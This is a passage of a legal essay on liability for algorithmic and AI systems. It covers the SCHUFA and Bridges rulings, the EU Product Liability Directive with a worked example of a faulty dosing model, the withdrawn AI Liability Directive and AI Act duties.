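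If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian statute generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the judges held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance.

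| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Which of her data the company used, and how they led to the result | The person |
| How different data would have changed the result | The person, if this is how the company explains it |
| Formulas or weights that the company claims are trade secrets | The authority or court, which may pass on all, some or none |
| Other people's data needed to check the explanation | The authority or court, on the same terms |

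US lending law requires the lender to give reasons, whereas in Europe a comparable duty can now fall on the company that built the score. That company has a direct reason to make its model explainable, and it can't refuse to explain it just by calling it proprietary. An explanation of one person's score still can't reveal a disparity between groups. A court with the formula and a year of other people's scores might be able to find one, but its task is only to decide what CK may see.

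### A police force that couldn't check its supplier's software

English courts have dealt with a customer in the same position as the bank in the SCHUFA case. South Wales Police used NeoFace Watch, a facial-recognition product made by NEC, to compare faces in crowds with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged this, partly under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) presents the case as a question of who should have to test an algorithm for discrimination, the government or the affected person.

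Nobody had shown that the software was biased, and a lower court had counted this in the police force's favor. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal said that this put "the cart before the horse", because the purpose of the public sector equality duty is to make an authority look for information it might otherwise overlook.

The force relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. The officer saw no racial bias, since 98.5 percent of the people falsely matched were "white north European". But the force had deleted the data on everyone who passed the cameras without an alert, so it didn't know the racial makeup of the crowds. About 205 of the people falsely matched were white and three were not. If the cameras scanned 100,000 faces, the false match rate for people who weren't white would be about an eighth of the white rate if there were 10,000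 of them, and about seven times the white rate if there were only 200.

A manager at the supplier told the court that the training data included a wide range of ethnicities and roughly equal numbers of men and women, but that its precise makeup was commercially sensitive. An expert for Bridges replied that South Wales Police couldn't assess the software for bias without that information. The court did not choose between their evidence. It found the secrecy understandable, but held that the duty belonged to the force, which couldn't delegate it. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software did not have an unacceptable bias. The court also found that having officers check each match was not enough, because people make mistakes too and the force still lacked the information.

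Unlike HUD's 2019 draft, the judgment leaves the problem of access to the customer. The force could presumably have commissioned a test on volunteers whose sex and ethnicity it knew, without seeing the training data. It could also have bought from a supplier that allowed such tests.

Section 149 mostly binds public authorities, so it would not apply to an ordinary private landlord. Its duty concerns the process and doesn't guarantee unbiased software. Bridges won only a declaration that the force had broken the law.

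### Which software companies the new directive covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products. Under the new directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

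The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly covers software. Its recitals treat AI providers as manufacturers whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. A company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

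If a medical-device company builds a dosing product on another developer's model and a defect in the model injures a patient, the patient can recover the full amount from either company. The developer has a defense if the defect came from the dosing product's design or from the device company's instructions to the developer. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable even if somebody else built it.

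The companies cannot reduce by contract what they owe the patient, but they can divide the cost among themselves. A device company may agree, for instance, not to seek reimbursement from a small software supplier. This protects small developers from a ruinous claim by a customer, but it gives them less reason to test.

A deployer can become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original maker's control and then putting it into service. Product safety law may define what counts as substantial. If it doesn't, the modification must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and create a new hazard or change or increase an existing one. A hospital that retrains an adult dosing model for use on children would probably become a manufacturer, while one that only caps the doses probably wouldn't. The modifier isn't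 liable if it proves that the defect lay in a part the modification didn't affect.

Developers often keep changing software after they sell it. As long as a developer can still supply updates, it can't escape liability by showing that a software defect arose after the sale. It is also responsible if a model it designed to keep learning later behaves dangerously. Software that is substantially updated counts as a new product, so an older model could come under the directive after such an update.

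Developers have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although EU countries may restrict it. The recitals define that state as the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the developer knew. A developer therefore can't use the defense for a defect that a standard test would have revealed, even if it never ran the test. The RISE Act, a bill in the US Congress, would probably give that developer immunity.

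### One wrong dose, from claim to rebuttal

Suppose a German hospital buys the blood-thinner model from the discussion of the US bills, and the maker first put it on the market in January 2027. For a patient with weak kidneys, the model's recommended dose is 10 milligrams a day, although a published table lists 4. The doctor follows the recommendation, and the patient has a serious bleed that costs her €900,000 in treatment and lost income.

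1. She sues the maker and shows the court her kidney results, the recommended dose, the published table and the record of her bleed. She doesn't yet have to prove a defect, but only to present enough evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. She asks for the maker's test results by kidney function, the log of her case and the version history. The court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can require the maker to compile the evidence and present it in an understandable form. To protect trade secrets, it can limit who sees the documents or attends the hearing.
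3. Depending on what the maker does, the court may presume that the model was defective, as the table shows.
4. She also needs to link the defect to her injury. If the court has established that the model was defective, it presumes the link when the damage is typical of such a defect, as bleeding is of an overdose. The directive doesn't state whether a presumed defect counts as an established one, so the maker may contest this step.
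5. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

| What happens after the court's order | Effect on the patient's case |
|---|---|
| The maker withholds test results that it has | The court presumes a defect |
| The model didn't keep logs that safety law required | The court presumes a defect, if the requirement was meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| The maker discloses its evidence, but proving the case is still excessively difficult | The court presumes a defect, the causal link or both, if she shows that what it presumes is likely |
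| The maker's results show that 21 percent of doses are wrong for patients with weak kidneys | She has direct evidence of a defect |

The third row matters most for opaque models. The recitals list machine learning among the technologies that can make proof excessively difficult. The patient has to argue that her case is too difficult to prove in the usual way, but she doesn't have to explain how the model works or why that makes causation hard to show. She could show that a defect was likely by proving that the dose was two and a half times the published figure and that the model had given similar doses to other patients with weak kidneys.

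To rebut the presumption, the maker might rerun the exact version the hospital used, since a general certificate of good management wouldn't explain the patient's dose. If the software recommends 4 milligrams for her real kidney result, and the log shows that a nurse entered the wrong number, the maker would have a strong answer. The patient could still argue that a safe product should have caught such a foreseeable mistake. The maker might instead prove that another drug caused the bleeding.

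If a defect and the hospital's carelessness both contributed to the harm, the maker still owes the patient the full amount, but may be able to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

### Rejected applicants and ordinary deployers

A tenant, borrower or job applicant rejected because of a flawed score will usually have no claim under the directive. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. According to the recitals, discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses don't create liability under it on their own. A rejected tenant who developed depression might try to claim for that illness, but she would have to show that the score was unsafe, not just unfair.

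The directive also doesn't cover a deployer that uses a product as supplied, though the deployer may still be liable under other laws. The hospital in the example is neither a manufacturer nor a seller, so the patient would have to sue it for malpractice under national law. A bank or landlord is in the same position if it uses another company's score, but not if it built the model for its own use or substantially modified someone else's.

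Discrimination law gives the rejected tenant more help. Under EU equality directives, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove there was none. In *Danfoss*, a 1989 case about a pay system that employees couldn't understand, the EU court held that once a worker proved that women earned less than men on average, the employer had to show that the system was not discriminatory. A tenant facing a secret score could make a similar argument, but she would first need figures for other applicants, which the landlord and the scoring company hold.

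A directive also needs national laws to put it into effect, and EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to pass them. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria will probably miss the deadline. Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) on December 4 that the government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian patient may have to rely on the older law until the new one passes.

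### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered some of these gaps. It would have helped people bring claims under national fault law, including discrimination claims, against deployers as well as developers. A court could have ordered either one to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, and presumed that it had breached its duty of care if it refused. If the claimant established the defendant's fault and showed that it had probably influenced the model's output, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the output.

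The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. A tenant who now sues her landlord for carelessly using an untested score may get some help from discrimination law. Otherwise, she will normally have to prove that the landlord was careless and that a careful landlord would have avoided the harm. She can't easily show what a test would have found if nobody ran one. National courts may ease her burden of proof, but the rules differ between countries, and the missing information will often help the landlord.

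The withdrawal is still controversial. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist member Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain.

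Kokalari's answer is only partly convincing, because the AI Act regulates what companies must do and doesn't give injured people a general right to compensation. The duties it imposes could still produce evidence for their lawsuits.

### Who must inform whom under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, high-risk systems include most hiring tools and credit scores. The Act gives most of the documentation work for these systems to the developer, which it calls the provider. The developer must test the system, keep technical records, build in logging and give deployers instructions that cover its accuracy, limitations and known or foreseeable risks. Companies that supply components for the system must agree in writing to give the developer the information and technical access it needs. Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on those models.

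Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and retain the logs they control. If they notice a serious risk, they must tell the developer. They must also explain many high-risk decisions to the people affected. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it takes on the developer's duties. The high-risk list doesn't name private landlords' tenant scores, although such a score might count as a credit score if it evaluates creditworthiness.

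The EU has delayed most of these high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The delay also affects product liability, because a court can presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement. A patient injured in 2027 can't rely on a requirement that doesn't apply yet, but she can still rely on safety rules already in force, such as those for medical devices.

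### The case against presumptions

A company may have to pay experts, compile records and protect trade secrets before a court decides whether a claim has merit. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an article for insurance brokers, warns that Germany's new product liability law may also leave businesses with gaps in their insurance coverage.

Companies may therefore pay to settle weak claims. Suppose a patient demands €100,000 but has a 10 percent chance of winning, and disclosure and experts would cost the maker €40,000. Her claim is worth €10,000 on average, but defending it would cost the maker an average of €50,000, so the maker might settle for several times the claim's value. The problem is smaller in countries where the loser pays the winner's costs. If the maker could recover all its costs whenever it won, its expected cost would fall to €14,000. But an injured patient may not have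 the money to pay those costs.

Disclosure can also expose trade secrets, even if the court restricts access. An expert who studies a model for one lawsuit may work for a competitor the next year and can't forget what she learned. A developer might therefore withhold evidence, accept the presumption of a defect and risk paying damages to protect its secrets, especially if the claim is small.

These are good arguments for requiring a plausible claim and limiting what courts can order, as the directive does, but weaker arguments against having any presumption. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* observes that disclosure moves some of the investigative work to those best placed to bear it. The maker can rerun its model for a few euros, while the patient might spend years trying to reconstruct it. A maker with good evidence can also rebut the presumption, so the rule is hardest on makers that can't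 explain what their product did.

### Better records or better legal files?

Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose only evidence it already has, and can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose it. A maker that never compared its product's results across levels of kidney function has no comparison to disclose, so this presumption doesn't penalize it for not testing. The patient would instead have to use the presumption for complex cases or show that safety law required the test. Mandatory logs and tests therefore matter, and the AI Act's delay leaves a gap in those requirements.

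Makers still have good reason to keep records that would help them rebut a presumption, such as saved versions, logs of individual cases and tests on relevant groups. Engineers also need these records to find and fix faults. Without the old version and the log, the maker in the example could not have shown that the nurse had entered the wrong number.

The reward for interpretability is more conditional. If experts can trace how the model chose a dose, the patient may no longer face excessive difficulty proving her claim, and the court may hold her to the ordinary standard of proof. That helps a maker whose model was sound. If the model was defective, interpretability makes the defect easier to prove, so a maker that doubts its product might prefer to keep it opaque and contest the presumption. This is risky, because the maker might then be unable to explain a suspicious result.

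Some companies will invest mainly in legal files. The directive lets courts protect legally privileged material. If national privilege rules allow it, a developer could keep some tests privileged, as Workday did, and disclose only the favorable ones. Courts could limit this by giving little weight to tests that don't cover the injured person's situation. No court has yet applied the new presumptions, so it is unclear how much they will change developers' behavior.

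Herbosch argues in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* for narrow procedural safeguards, such as solid documentation, anchored in existing law. In product liability, a safeguard of this kind could require developers to save each version of a system, log its use and test it on the groups it is meant to serve. A developer that skipped the tests would then have broken a safety requirement, so a court could presume a defect even without test results to disclose. The same records could help a rejected tenant or job applicant, but only if discrimination law gave her access to them.
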